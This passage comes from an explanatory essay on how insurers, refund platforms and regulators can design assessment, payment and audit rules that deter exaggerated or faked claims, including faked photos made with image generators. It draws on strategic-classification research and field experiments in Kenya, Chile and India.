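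In general, if exaggeration costs claimants c per point, they will exaggerate by up to 1/c points, and the right threshold is 6 + 1/c. The scale stops at 10, so this works only if c is at least 0.25. At lower costs, the best the insurer can do is set the threshold at 10 and pay some undeserving claims.

| Cost per point | Most points worth faking | Best threshold on the scale | Lowest severity paid | Share of undeserving claims paid |
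|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 17% |
| 0.125 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100% |

At a cost of 0.1, a claimant with no damage can submit a 10 and break even. Everyone can now pass any threshold on the scale, so the photos no longer help the insurer decide whom to pay.

### What cheap image generation does to photos

Image generators make exaggeration easier, which moves an insurer down the table. They probably also make the effort depend less on how much the claimant exaggerates. A convincing crease takes more work than a convincing scratch with a hammer or an ordinary photo editor, but with a generator the claimant only has to change a word in the prompt.

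Suppose a fake of any severity costs the same flat amount. If that amount is less than 1, everyone the insurer would otherwise refuse can send a fake that clears any threshold it sets. If it is more than 1, nobody fakes and a threshold of 6 is correct. Raising the threshold doesn't help in either case, because it would only cause more of the deserving claimants to fake evidence or go unpaid.

A bigger lie probably takes at least somewhat more effort and risk, because the claimant has to defend it. A driver who submits a picture of a crushed door may have to explain how she drove home, and a larger claim is more likely to bring an inspector. But this effort and risk come from the story, the other documents and the threat of an audit. The photo's value as evidence therefore increasingly depends on things outside the photo that make faking it difficult or risky.

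A more general result in the paper by Hardt and colleagues points the same way. They pay particular attention to costs that they call separable, which have the form:

c(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x))

Roughly, c₂(y) is the cost of producing submission y from nothing, and c₁(x) is the part of that cost the claimant avoids because of what she really has. A family that owns 50 books and wants to show 100 pays only for the other 50. In the severity example, both functions are 0.5 times the severity.

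Under such costs, a claimant passes if her c₁ is within 1 of the lowest cost of any submission the rule accepts. Even an elaborate rule therefore only sets a cutoff on c₁. An assessor that knows the costs can find the best cutoff from past examples with little computation, even if the true difference between good and bad claims is too complicated to learn.

By the same argument, no rule can distinguish between two claimants who can produce acceptable evidence equally easily, even if only one of them deserves to be paid. Generators that anyone can use reduce the difference in how easily honest and dishonest claimants can produce it.

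When costs don't have this structure, finding a rule even close to the best is NP-hard, so no known method can do it in reasonable time for every large problem. This is true even if the costs behave like ordinary distances.

Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer who removes a malware link from a message defeats the purpose of sending it, so spammers have a strong reason not to make that change. The classifier beat a standard one even when the researchers somewhat misjudged how much spammers would lose by making each change and there was little gaming. The researchers used real reviews but simulated the spammers' responses.

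### What if the insurer misjudges the claimants?

The threshold of 8 works as intended only if the cost is exactly 0.5 per point. If new software has lowered the cost to 0.2 and the insurer hasn't noticed, it will pay everyone from 3 up, including half the undeserving. If the cost is really 1, the insurer will pay only those from 7 up and refuse a quarter of the deserving.

Claimants also differ in how easily they can exaggerate. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, point out that manipulation does not harm prediction if everyone is equally good at it, because it shifts everyone's evidence by the same amount and the assessor can subtract the shift. It does harm prediction when the shift varies. Suppose exaggerating costs half the claimants 0.5 per point and the other half 0.2. With any threshold from 8 to 10, the assessor then gets 15% of claims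 wrong. At 8, all the mistakes are payments to skilled exaggerators, and at 10, two-thirds are refusals of deserving people who are bad at exaggerating.

Another assumption of the model is that everyone who can gain by exaggerating does so. Suppose instead that 80% of claimants always tell the truth. A threshold of 6 now gets 4% of claims wrong, while a threshold of 8 gets 16% wrong because it refuses honest people with damage between 6 and 8. In this example, 8 is better only if more than half of claimants exaggerate whenever it pays. If the true share is close to the 13% who admitted in Admiral's survey to having inflated a claim, an insurer that designs its rule as if everyone exaggerates whenever it pays will get more claims wrong.

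In the basic model each claimant plays alone against the assessor, but in practice one person's exaggeration affects others. If the insurer raises its threshold because of cheats, the honest driver with damage of 7 loses her payment. The effect is different when claimants compete for a fixed number of payments, as the applicants who hid text in their résumés competed for places in a ranking. If a relief fund can help only the 40% of households with the worst damage, and every household exaggerates by the same amount, the fund helps the same households as it would if everyone told the truth, and the effort spent exaggerating is wasted.

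### Should the insurer keep its rule secret?

A claimant who doesn't know the rule has to guess. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models this by giving claimants beliefs about which rule the assessor uses. The claimant then chooses the submission that maximises the probability of passing under those beliefs, minus the cost.

Suppose claimants in the severity example think the threshold is equally likely to be 6 or 8, and each point again costs 0.5. A claimant at 4.5 would have to spend 0.75 to reach 6, for only a 50% chance of a payment worth 1, so she doesn't try. If the threshold is actually 6, the insurer pays everyone from 5 up rather than from 4 up, so keeping the threshold secret halves the insurer's mistakes.

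But suppose the threshold is really 8. A claimant with damage of 6.5 knows she has a 50% chance of approval if she reports truthfully. Exaggerating to 8 would raise that to 100% but cost her 0.75, so she tells the truth and the insurer refuses her claim. Every claimant with damage between 6 and 7 does the same, so the insurer gets 10% of claims wrong, whereas it would have made no mistakes with a published rule.

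| True threshold | Claims decided wrongly if published | Claims decided wrongly if secret |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 10% |
| 8 | 0% | 10% |

Secrecy therefore helps an insurer that has ignored exaggeration but hurts one that has allowed for it. Cohen and colleagues credit Ghalme and others with first showing that an assessor can make more mistakes by hiding its rule than by revealing it.

They add that the best policy may be to reveal part of the rule. In their example, a technology firm tells job candidates which topics an interview will cover, which lets good candidates prepare but tells weak ones too little to bluff. Similarly, an insurer could tell drivers to include the number plate and a wide view without revealing how it scores the dent. Working out the ideal amount to reveal is NP-hard if claimants can hold any beliefs, and an insurer would first have to find out what they believe.

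Claimants also learn from experience. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies an assessor that updates its rule after every claim but reveals only its past rules. Claimants respond to a weighted average of these rules. The most recent has weight 1, the one before it γ, then γ², and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1.

Making claimants guess each rule, rather than publishing it in advance, can multiply the assessor's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. In other cases, the multiplier is the number of different truthful submissions that could be altered to produce the same one. This is partly because claimants who know they can't pass a published rule have no reason to alter their evidence, so the assessor sees honest evidence in the claims it refuses. Claimants who are guessing may alter their evidence and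 still fail, so the assessor loses that information.

These multipliers assume the worst possible sequence of claimants, an assessor that doesn't randomise, and a setting where some rule would have made no mistakes. They may be much smaller for ordinary claimants. The result still undermines the common intuition that hiding a rule can't make an assessor less accurate.

### An experiment in Kenya

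All of this is theory or simulation. The best evidence on how real people respond comes from a field experiment in Nairobi. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight first reported it in their 2020 paper, and the figures here come from a later version, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025).

In Kenya, many people borrow through apps that set credit limits partly according to how applicants use their phones, and some borrowers have learned which habits raise their limits. Financial regulations prevented researchers studying this behavior from making loans, so they built an app that paid weekly rewards instead. It ran on the phones of 1,557 adults and recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use, such as the number of calls and texts.

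The researchers first measured manipulation costs. In some weeks participants received a flat payment, which showed how they normally used their phones. In others, the app paid them to change one randomly chosen habit at a random rate, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers assumed that the cost of changing a habit rises with the square of the change:

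cost = ½ × a × (change)²

The best response is then to change the habit by the reward per action divided by a. The estimated value of a was 0.03 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call, so a reward of one cent per action would produce about 33 extra texts a week but only two extra calls. Habits that depend on other people, such as receiving calls, were harder to change. The variation in the length of a person's calls was also harder to change than the average length. The most skilled tenth of participants found manipulation at least twice as easy as the least skilled tenth did.

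The researchers then built two kinds of rule for guessing personal characteristics from phone use. The standard rule used the behaviors that had predicted the characteristic in the flat-payment weeks. The robust rule also accounted for how people would respond to it. To guess income, the standard rule added 0.625 cents to the reward for each call made and subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The robust rule put 13% less weight on calls and 73% less on texts, because people can easily change how many texts they send.

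Finally, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it guessed that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. It randomly assigned them to one of the two rules and either hid the rule or disclosed it. According to the paper's online appendix (2026), people who saw the rule received a plain-language formula that added or subtracted a set number of shillings for every ten calls or texts. They could also move sliders to see what different habits would earn.

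The table shows the typical payment error across all the characteristics. An error is the difference between what the app paid and what it would have paid with accurate information about the person.

| | Rule hidden | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard decision rule raised the error by 23%, while disclosing a robust rule raised it by only 9.3%. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021), but for income alone, the robust rule's advantage could be noise (p = 0.495).

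The experiment supports the central idea of strategic classification, that an assessor can measure manipulation costs in advance and use them to choose a better rule. The size of the benefit is less clear. Phone use explained under 3% of the differences in income and intelligence, so even without manipulation, a rule based on it was hardly more accurate for these targets than paying everyone the same amount. The overall result also includes targets such as the number of texts a person sent in an earlier week, which are much closer to the habits people could change.

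The robust rule would have been about 2% less accurate than the standard rule in weeks when nobody had a reason to manipulate. The cost model forecast the robust rule's performance better than the standard rule's. When the rules were disclosed, it predicted an error of $4.02 for the robust rule, close to the actual $4.13, but $7.78 for the standard rule, far above the actual $4.64. Participants exploited the standard rule much less than the model predicted.

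In this experiment, the hidden standard rule was more accurate than the disclosed robust one, and people guessing at a hidden rule changed their habits in the wrong direction more often than the right one. But nobody faced a hidden rule after seeing a disclosed one for the same characteristic, and each challenge lasted only a week, while determined cheats have more time. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a man who studied an African lender's approvals for several months using 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

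An insurer that wanted to copy the method would have to measure the cost of faking claims, since guessing it may not be good enough. When the researchers asked 171 people, some of them specialists, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards, the costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, rules based on these guesses did substantially better than the standard rule for one characteristic and about as well for another.

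The time and money needed to deceive the insurer would also be different. A participant in Nairobi had to make real phone calls to look richer, and each extra call took time and money, whereas someone can generate a photo without doing anything to the car.

### Can the insurer just keep retraining?

Many companies deal with manipulation by retraining their models on recent cases. They fit each new version to the way people responded to the previous one, without accounting for how people will respond to the new version.

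In the severity example, suppose the insurer starts with a threshold of 6 and later learns the truth about every claim. It sees many claims at exactly 6, nearly all of them exaggerated, so it raises the threshold a little. Claimants then exaggerate to meet the new threshold, and the insurer raises it again. This continues until the threshold reaches 7, where the claims at the threshold come from people whose true severity is between 5 and 7. Half of them deserve payment, so the insurer sees no further reason in the data to raise the threshold. It therefore stops at 7 and wrongly pays 10% of all claims, although a threshold of 8 would have produced no mistakes.

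Retraining can also fail to settle on one rule. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a rule based on three habits, one of which was both the most predictive and the easiest to change. The standard rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded, compared with 7 for the robust rule. Retraining the standard rule reduced its error to about 1,500, but retraining again brought it back to about 4,200. The rule was alternating between relying on the easily changed habit and ignoring it, and it was still doing so after 1,000 rounds.

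They chose these conditions to show how badly retraining can go, and each new version of the model learned only from the latest round. In a similar simulation in the paper's 2020 version, the model learned from all past rounds. Its error fell from about 4,000 to 4.4 after three rounds of retraining and to 2.1 after 100, compared with 1.9 for the robust rule. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, the model came close to the robust rule's performance after four rounds of retraining, but further retraining made its predictions worse, slightly for income and more seriously for intelligence. An insurer that retrains should therefore check each version against claims made in response to it.

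### How many submissions could each claimant send?

An assessor can learn only if claimants are limited in what they can send. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) represents the options as a graph, with an arrow from each truthful submission to every other submission the claimant could send instead. The graph can include sudden jumps as well as gradual exaggeration. The limit is k, the largest number of arrows leaving any one point.

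If the assessor can train on both the truthful and the altered version of each claim, the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of k. If it has to learn while deciding real claims, and sees only what claimants chose to send, the number of mistakes it makes can grow in proportion to k. When k goes from 10 to 1,000, the number of examples needed roughly triples, while the number of mistakes can grow a hundredfold. If k has no limit, even very simple distinctions between good and bad claims can become impossible to learn.

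Insurers are closer to the second case, because an image generator gives a claimant a practically unlimited number of ways to alter a photo, whereas cropping it or choosing a different angle gives her only a few. Insurers are also worse off than the assessor in the theory, who learns the truth about every claim after deciding it. However, the graph includes only alterations that a claimant would be willing to make, so anything that makes most fakes not worth sending also makes the assessor's task learnable again.

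### Claimants who improve instead of cheating

Some responses to a rule are welcome. Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2022), in *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve*, give the example of a loan applicant who can raise her credit score in two ways. She can move her spending between credit cards, which doesn't make her more likely to repay, or take a course in money management, which might.

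A bank could raise its threshold just enough to cancel out the credit card trick, as the insurer did by moving from 6 to 8. This would sort the applicants correctly, but the bank would miss the chance to turn some bad risks into good ones. If the course is the easiest way for applicants to raise their scores, the bank can publish its true standard, and those who take the course to meet it will become creditworthy.

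Insurance claims offer less room for this, because after an accident the driver can improve the evidence but can't change who hit her car. Before an accident she can do more, such as fit a dashcam or photograph the car when the policy starts. A rule that rewards such records makes honest claims easier to prove.

Ahmadi and colleagues also study an assessor that publishes a list of acceptable proofs and pays anyone who supplies one. Suppose a shop refunds buyers who send a photo of the damage, show it on a live video call or return the item. The shop wants to pay as many honest buyers as possible without paying any false claims. It can start with the full list and remove any proof that is the cheapest profitable option for some dishonest buyer. If it removes photos, some dishonest buyers may switch to video calls, so the shop repeats the check until no dishonest buyer can profit.

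This simple procedure finds the longest list that lets through no false claims, and so serves the most honest buyers. Most shops would tolerate a few false refunds in exchange for helping more honest buyers, but choosing the best list then becomes NP-hard. The procedure leaves an empty list if cheats can fake every proof the shop is considering for less than the refund is worth. The shop then has to find a new kind of proof or make cheating more expensive.

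## Which payment and audit rules deter false claims?

A shop or an insurer can make false claims less profitable even when cheats can fake every kind of proof. It can pay less for losses that are easy to exaggerate, check some claims, and punish people it catches lying. Economists have studied these choices since the 1970s, with different assumptions about how claimants can manipulate their evidence.

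### When missing evidence counts against the claimant

Some evidence is easy to withhold but practically impossible to forge. Suppose an insurer reimburses owners of stolen bicycles for the purchase price. The shop will confirm the price directly to the insurer, but only if the owner gives permission. Prices are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $1,000.

If the insurer pays the average price of $500 to owners who withhold permission to see what their bicycle cost, everyone whose bicycle cost more will give permission. The remaining bicycles cost $250 on average, so the insurer cuts the payment to $250, and owners whose bicycles cost more than that give permission too. This continues until the only owners who withhold permission are those whose bicycles cost almost nothing, so the insurer can assume this of anyone who withholds it.

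The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Both versions assume that claimants can withhold information but cannot lie. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) gives the example of a salesman who shows a customer a chart indicating that one furnace model has a low lifetime cost. A customer who follows the argument will wonder which other charts the salesman chose not to show.

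The argument fails if some honest people have no evidence. Suppose a quarter of the owners bought their bicycles from shops that have since closed, and the insurer can't tell who they are. It would then pay about $333 to everyone who doesn't confirm a price. Half of these people have no record, and their bicycles cost $500 on average. The other half hide their records because they show prices below $333, and their bicycles cost $167 on average. The payment equals the average price across both groups, but it underpays the first group and overpays the second.

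If only one owner in a hundred had no record, the payment for a claim submitted without one would fall to $91, and few people would gain by hiding a price. An assessor that counts missing evidence against a claimant should therefore ask for evidence that almost every honest claimant has. The Chinese merchants who became suspicious when buyers had thrown away mouldy fruit were asking for evidence that many honest buyers lack.

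The argument also assumes that revealing evidence puts no burden on the party and that the assessor is suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the second assumption in an experiment. The theory predicts that almost everyone will reveal what they know, but participants revealed their private information only when it was favourable. Many of the participants who had to interpret silence were not sceptical enough of it unless they received repeated feedback. Refund desks get little such feedback, because they seldom learn which claims were false.

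### Insuring only the losses worth checking

If claimants can forge evidence, the assessor may have to pay to find out the truth. Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) studies an insurance contract in which only the insured person knows the size of a loss until somebody pays for a check, which always reveals it. The two sides agree in advance which losses to check and what the insurer will pay for each loss.

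An insurer must pay the same amount for every loss it doesn't check, because claimants would otherwise report whichever unchecked loss paid most. If that amount were $200, everyone would claim it, including people who had lost nothing, and the insurer would have to add $200 to every premium. Under the best contract, the insurer therefore pays nothing for losses below some cutoff and checks every loss above it. This is Townsend's explanation for deductibles, such as the $500 that the driver with the dented door pays out of pocket.

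Townsend also shows that random checks can do better than guaranteed ones. If a liar would lose more from a guaranteed check than she could gain by lying, the insurer can save money by checking slightly less often and still deter her. If it could impose penalties of any size, it would hardly need to check at all. Townsend describes the advantage of random checks as a major criticism of his own main result.

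Claimants may also try to make checks harder, for example by having a damaged car repaired before an inspector can see it. *Hardball and the soft touch* (Bond and Crocker, 1997) studies claimants who spend money to raise the insurer's cost of verifying their losses. The best contract discourages this partly by overpaying losses that are easy to monitor. On this logic, an insurer might waive part of the deductible for a driver who lets an inspector see the damage straight away.

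### When nobody can check the loss

Some losses are almost impossible to verify, such as neck pain after a collision or cash in a stolen wallet. *Is Honesty the Best Policy?* (Crocker and Morgan, 1998) studies insurance for losses that claimants can exaggerate at a cost. In the best contract, the payment rises by less than a dollar for each extra dollar claimed, which overpays small losses and underpays large ones.

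Suppose that exaggerating a loss by e dollars costs the claimant e²/2,000 dollars in effort and risk, so each extra dollar is harder to add than the last. If the insurer pays every claim in full, she will exaggerate by $1,000, at a cost of $500. If it pays 60 cents for each extra dollar claimed, she will exaggerate by $600, at a cost of $180. The insurer could eliminate exaggeration by paying everyone the same amount, but then people with large losses would have very little insurance. The best contract weighs the insurance it provides against the effort claimants waste on exaggeration.

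*Insurance Fraud and Optimal Claims Settlement Strategies* (Crocker and Tennyson, 2002) applies this idea to claims against the insurer of the person who caused an accident. It concludes that an insurer should systematically underpay such claims at the margin, though the threat of lawsuits limits how much it can underpay. Crocker and Tennyson found support for the theory in nearly 13,000 claims for car-related injuries, according to the University of Michigan Business School's *Study Shows Insurers Underpay Claims To Discourage Fraud*. Hays (2002) reports in *Study: Auto Insurers Underpay On Claims* that the underpaid claims were for lost wages and soft-tissue injuries, such as sprains. An organisation representing insurers denied that insurers underpaid these claims deliberately.

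The payments fit the theory, but insurers might also pay less for a sprain because they think the claimant has already exaggerated it, or because such injuries are hard to prove in court.

This kind of deterrence depends on larger lies costing more, so cheap image generation weakens it. If a claimant could fake evidence of $1,000 of extra damage for a flat $50, the insurer would have to pay less than five cents per extra dollar claimed to make the lie unprofitable. Honest claimants would then have almost no coverage for that part of their losses.

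### Giving manipulable evidence less weight

Reducing the payment per dollar claimed can also make payments more accurate. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study an assessor that wants each payment to match the true loss and ignores what claimants spend on exaggeration. In insurance terms, its rule is:

payment = fixed amount + weight × claimed loss

Claimants exaggerate in proportion to the weight, but some are better at it than others. Suppose half of them can't exaggerate, while the other half face the cost described above and exaggerate by $1,000 times the weight. True losses have a standard deviation of $500 and are unrelated to skill at exaggerating. The insurer can't tell the two groups apart, but it sets the fixed amount so that payments are right on average.

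| Weight on the claimed loss | Exaggeration by those who can | Typical payment error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | $1,000 | $500 |
| 0.68 | $680 | $281 |
| 0.59 | $590 | $269 |
| 0 | $0 | $500 |

The typical error here is the square root of the average squared error. An insurer that puts full weight on the claimed loss does no better than if it ignored the claims and paid everyone the same amount. If it repeatedly adjusts the weight to fit the latest claims, it can settle at 0.68, the only weight that fits the claims people make in response to it. The best weight is lower, 0.59, because claims become more informative when people have less reason to exaggerate.

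At a weight of 0.59, each extra dollar claimed is associated with about 74 cents of extra real loss. Judging by its own data, the insurer will therefore seem to be giving the claims too little weight. If it raises the weight, people will exaggerate more and the data will become less informative again. Frankel and Kartik conclude that an assessor should commit in advance to giving manipulable evidence less weight than seems right after the fact.

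In this example, allowing for exaggeration at all reduces the error from $500 to $281, and the commitment reduces it by only another $12. The size of the benefit will vary, but Frankel and Kartik prove that some reduction in weight always helps under their assumptions.

The most important assumption is that people differ in their ability to exaggerate. If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, the insurer could subtract that amount, as in the threshold model, and put full weight on the evidence. Competition can make a commitment to underuse evidence hard to keep. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that deliberately underused credit data would be at a disadvantage to its rivals, so governments might need to intervene.

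### How many claims does an insurer have to audit?

Giving evidence less weight reduces what a lie earns, while an audit makes it possible for the liar to lose money. Whether cheating pays depends on five quantities:

- G = the gain from a successful false claim
- c = the cost of faking the evidence
- F = the penalty for a claimant who is caught
- a = the audit rate, or the probability that the insurer audits the false claim
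- d = the detection rate, or the probability that an audit exposes it

The cheat pays c whatever happens. She loses F if an audit exposes her, which has a probability of a × d, and otherwise collects G. Her expected profit is:

(1 − ad)G − adF − c

Cheating doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which requires:

a ≥ (G − c) / (d(G + F))

Suppose a false claim pays $1,000, faking the evidence costs $100, and audits expose 80% of the false claims they examine. The audit rate needed to deter false claims then depends on the penalty.

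| Penalty | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|
| $0 | 112.5% |
| $125 | 100% |
| $1,000 | 56.3% |
| $4,000 | 22.5% |
| $10,000 | 10.2% |

An insurer that merely refuses the false claims it finds, without penalizing them, can't deter this kind of fraud even by auditing every claim. The cheat still has a 20% chance of collecting $1,000, which is worth $200 on average and costs her only $100.

Exaggeration can escape punishment in the same way. A driver who is owed $900 for a dent could gain another $420 by making it look like a crease, at almost no cost. If the insurer refuses the whole claim when it catches her, she risks losing the $900, and auditing about 40% of claims is enough to deter her. If the insurer still pays the undisputed $900, as insurers often do, the necessary audit rate rises to 125%, so even auditing every claim wouldn't deter her.

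With a $4,000 penalty, no audit rate is high enough to deter false claims if audits expose fewer than 18% of the false claims audited. So an inspector who can't tell a dent made by a hammer from one made by another car won't deter people from faking damage with a hammer, however many cars he inspects. More claims must also be audited when evidence is cheaper to fake. If the cost of faking it falls from $500 to $10, the necessary audit rate roughly doubles, from 12.5% to 24.8%.

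An insurer can save money by auditing suspicious claims more often than others. But a cheat can choose a photo and a story that raise little suspicion. To deter her, the insurer must set a high enough audit rate for the least suspicious false claim she knows how to make, so it has to audit some claims that look ordinary.

At $150 per audit, auditing 22.5% of claims costs about $34 per claim received. If this deterred all fraud, it would be worth the money as long as more than 3.4% of claims would otherwise be false. Every audit would then find an honest claimant, so the insurer would be tempted to stop, but it has to keep auditing to deter fraud. Randomly chosen audits also give it data for testing its assessor.

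The condition assumes that cheats know the audit rate and care only about their average profit. Some people won't lie even when it pays, and others will lie because they underestimate the risk, so the necessary rate is only a rough guide.

It also leaves out auditors' mistakes. A higher penalty lets the insurer audit fewer claims, but it makes each mistake worse for the honest claimant. Suppose auditors wrongly judge 2% of the honest claims they examine to be false. With a $4,000 penalty and the minimum audit rate, about one honest claimant in 220 loses $5,000, including the payment she was owed. With a $40,000 penalty, the insurer can cut its audit rate to 2.7%, and about one in 1,800 loses $41,000. The average loss per honest claimant is $22.50 in both cases, but the higher penalty concentrates it on fewer people, in ruinous amounts.

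Duncan and Nolan (2019), in *Disputes, debt, and equity*, examine a similar problem between lenders and entrepreneurs who dislike risk. They find that when the two sides may dispute what an entrepreneur earned, contracts with limited penalties and no random checks work better. Townsend, who assumed that checks are always right, reached the opposite conclusion about random checks.

### Refunds too small to investigate

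Deterring false claims for online refunds depends heavily on the penalty. Suppose a buyer can use a generated photo that costs nothing to claim a false refund of 20 yuan, and checks would expose 80% of such claims. If the platform closes the accounts of buyers it catches, the penalty is whatever the account was worth to them.

Checking 21% of requests is enough to deter a buyer whose long-standing account is worth 100 yuan from making false claims. If a check costs 10 yuan, this adds about 2 yuan to the cost of handling the average refund request. If one order in 20 leads to a request, it adds about 0.1 yuan to the cost of the average order. That is a tenth of the fruit seller's profit of one yuan, but probably affordable.

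A fraudster who can replace a closed account for 5 yuan is much harder to deter. The platform would have to check every request she makes, at 10 yuan each, to protect refunds of 20 yuan. If new accounts are free, even checking every request would not deter her. This is a problem on the Chinese platforms, where organised groups register accounts with grey-market phone numbers.

The platform could raise the penalty by making accounts harder to replace, or by making buyers who are caught repay earlier refunds as well. It could also refuse instant refunds to new accounts, so that a fraudster has to build up a history of real purchases before she can cheat, and loses more if her account is closed. Without a penalty, a policy of automatically approving small refunds relies on most buyers being honest even when they have nothing to lose by lying.

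### Fish sellers who learned from inspections

Cheats can learn to avoid audits or pass them. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, observed this in Chile, where the government bans sales of hake, a popular fish, every September while it reproduces. In September 2015, they and the national fisheries service ran an experiment on 106 circuits, groups of vendors who move together between street markets during the week.

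They randomly assigned 83 of the circuits to inspections, and randomly varied whether the visits followed a predictable schedule and whether inspectors came once or twice a week. Vendors caught selling illegal hake lost the fish and paid a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings. Meanwhile, people posing as shoppers made about 900 visits to stalls and tried to buy hake.

Compared with vendors in markets that had neither inspections nor a publicity campaign, inspected vendors became 17.8 percentage points less likely to sell fresh hake openly. But some still sold it by hiding it in a cooler, or by putting it on ice and saying it was from August, before the ban. Inspectors were much less likely to fine vendors who said this. When the researchers also counted hidden and supposedly frozen hake, the reduction was 13.0 points, which could be due to chance.

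Vendors used these tricks more as the month went on. By the end, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were hiding it or passing it off as frozen. Inspections raised the audit rate, but vendors also learned from them how to lower the detection rate.

Unpredictable inspections reduced sales of hake in any form by 19.2 points, compared with 6.0 points for predictable ones (p = 0.036 for the difference). Vendors who faced a predictable schedule could work out where inspectors would be and sell their hake elsewhere.

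Weekly visits reduced sales by 16.2 percentage points and twice-weekly visits by 7.0, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak plausibly suggest that frequent visits helped vendors learn the inspectors' weaknesses sooner. Their model also predicts that frequent visits eventually work better, once vendors have little left to learn, but the ban lasted only a month, which may have been too short to show this.

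The researchers also tested a campaign of letters, flyers and posters asking consumers to respect the ban. In areas without inspections, it reduced sales of hake in any form by 13.1 points, about as much as inspections did, although this estimate is also uncertain. Vendors exposed only to the campaign did not start hiding fish, presumably because it reduced demand without raising their risk of a fine.

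An insurer that inspects every claim above $1,000 is also predictable, and cheats who learn the threshold will claim $999. Choosing claims at random avoids this, but someone who files many claims can still learn what inspectors look for. So the insurer also has to vary what inspectors check and fix the weaknesses that cheats discover. In Chile, for example, inspectors could have stopped accepting ice as proof that the fish was old.

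### Auditors paid by the firms they audit

An audit is worth little if the auditor has a reason to lie. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to submit yearly reports from auditors they chose and paid. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared these reports with measurements that independent teams took at the same factories.

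The auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particles in the air, but the independent teams found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors also reported 73% of factories at 75–100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the independent measurements. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, less than the estimated cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably never took them.

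Duflo and colleagues changed the audit system for about half of the 473 factories in a two-year experiment. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditors from a central fund, with a flat fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year. Independent teams rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the factories. In the second year, the researchers also paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones.

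Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported higher pollution at the factories in the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from more honest people taking the work. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still placed 39% of factories just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the independent measurements.

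The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of this reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties. More honest audits thus changed how the audited factories behaved, as the audit condition predicts when a higher detection rate comes with a real penalty. Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

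A garage that inspects a damaged car for an insurance claim can have a similar conflict of interest. The driver may have chosen the garage, which earns more if it reports more damage. An inspector on the insurer's payroll may underreport damage because that saves his employer money. Under the Gujarat design, the insurer would assign inspectors at random, pay them the same whatever they find, and have someone independent of both sides recheck a sample of their reports.

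## How can evidence be collected so that faking it is harder?

Even honest inspectors cost money, so an insurer has a reason to collect evidence in ways that reduce the need for audits. In the earlier example, a false claim pays $1,000, audits expose 80% of the false claims they examine, and the penalty is $4,000. Each $100 added to the cost of faking evidence lowers the audit rate needed to deter cheats by 2.5 percentage points. At $150 per audit, that saves $3.75 per claim. A measure that adds $100 to the cost of faking is therefore worthwhile if it costs the insurer and an honest claimant a combined total of less than $3.75 per claim, or about 15 minutes of time at $15 an hour.

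A cheat will switch to the cheapest method that still works. If a generated photo costs her $1 and a photo of a neighbour's dented car takes $20 worth of time and effort, a perfect defence against generated photos raises her cost by only $19.

### Photos taken inside the insurer's app

An insurer can accept only photos that the claimant takes with the camera inside its app. The app can record the time and location and send each photo before anyone can edit it. This establishes roughly when and where the phone took the photo. It also blocks pictures from the internet, unless the claimant photographs one on a screen. Someone with more technical skill could tamper with the phone so that the app receives a false picture instead of the camera's.

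The app can't determine how old a dent is, but a car insurer could require photos at enrolment, as the Indian crop scheme does. Those photos would reveal a dent older than the policy, but they would not show who caused a later one.

### Requests the claimant couldn't predict

The assessor can also ask for new evidence after the claim arrives, such as a video in which the driver films from the number plate to the dent without a break and then opens the door. The unbroken shot ties the dent to the car, which a close-up and a separate wide photo do not. A cheat who has only a generated picture would need to fake a whole scene that looks consistent from angles she didn't choose, and a short deadline gives her less time to do it. The request doesn't expose a cheat who hit her own door with a hammer, because she can film the real dent.

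Chinese merchants already ask buyers for videos from several angles, but Zhang and colleagues report that buyers often refuse. A refusal is weak evidence of fraud, because an honest buyer may not think a small refund is worth the effort. A refusal also gives the merchant little leverage. Platforms that step in because a conversation seems to be escalating mostly side with the customer.

### File metadata

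A phone usually writes the date, the device model and sometimes the location into each photo file. Anyone can change this metadata with free software, so metadata that fits a party's story is weak support for it. Missing metadata is no reason for suspicion, because many messaging apps remove it.

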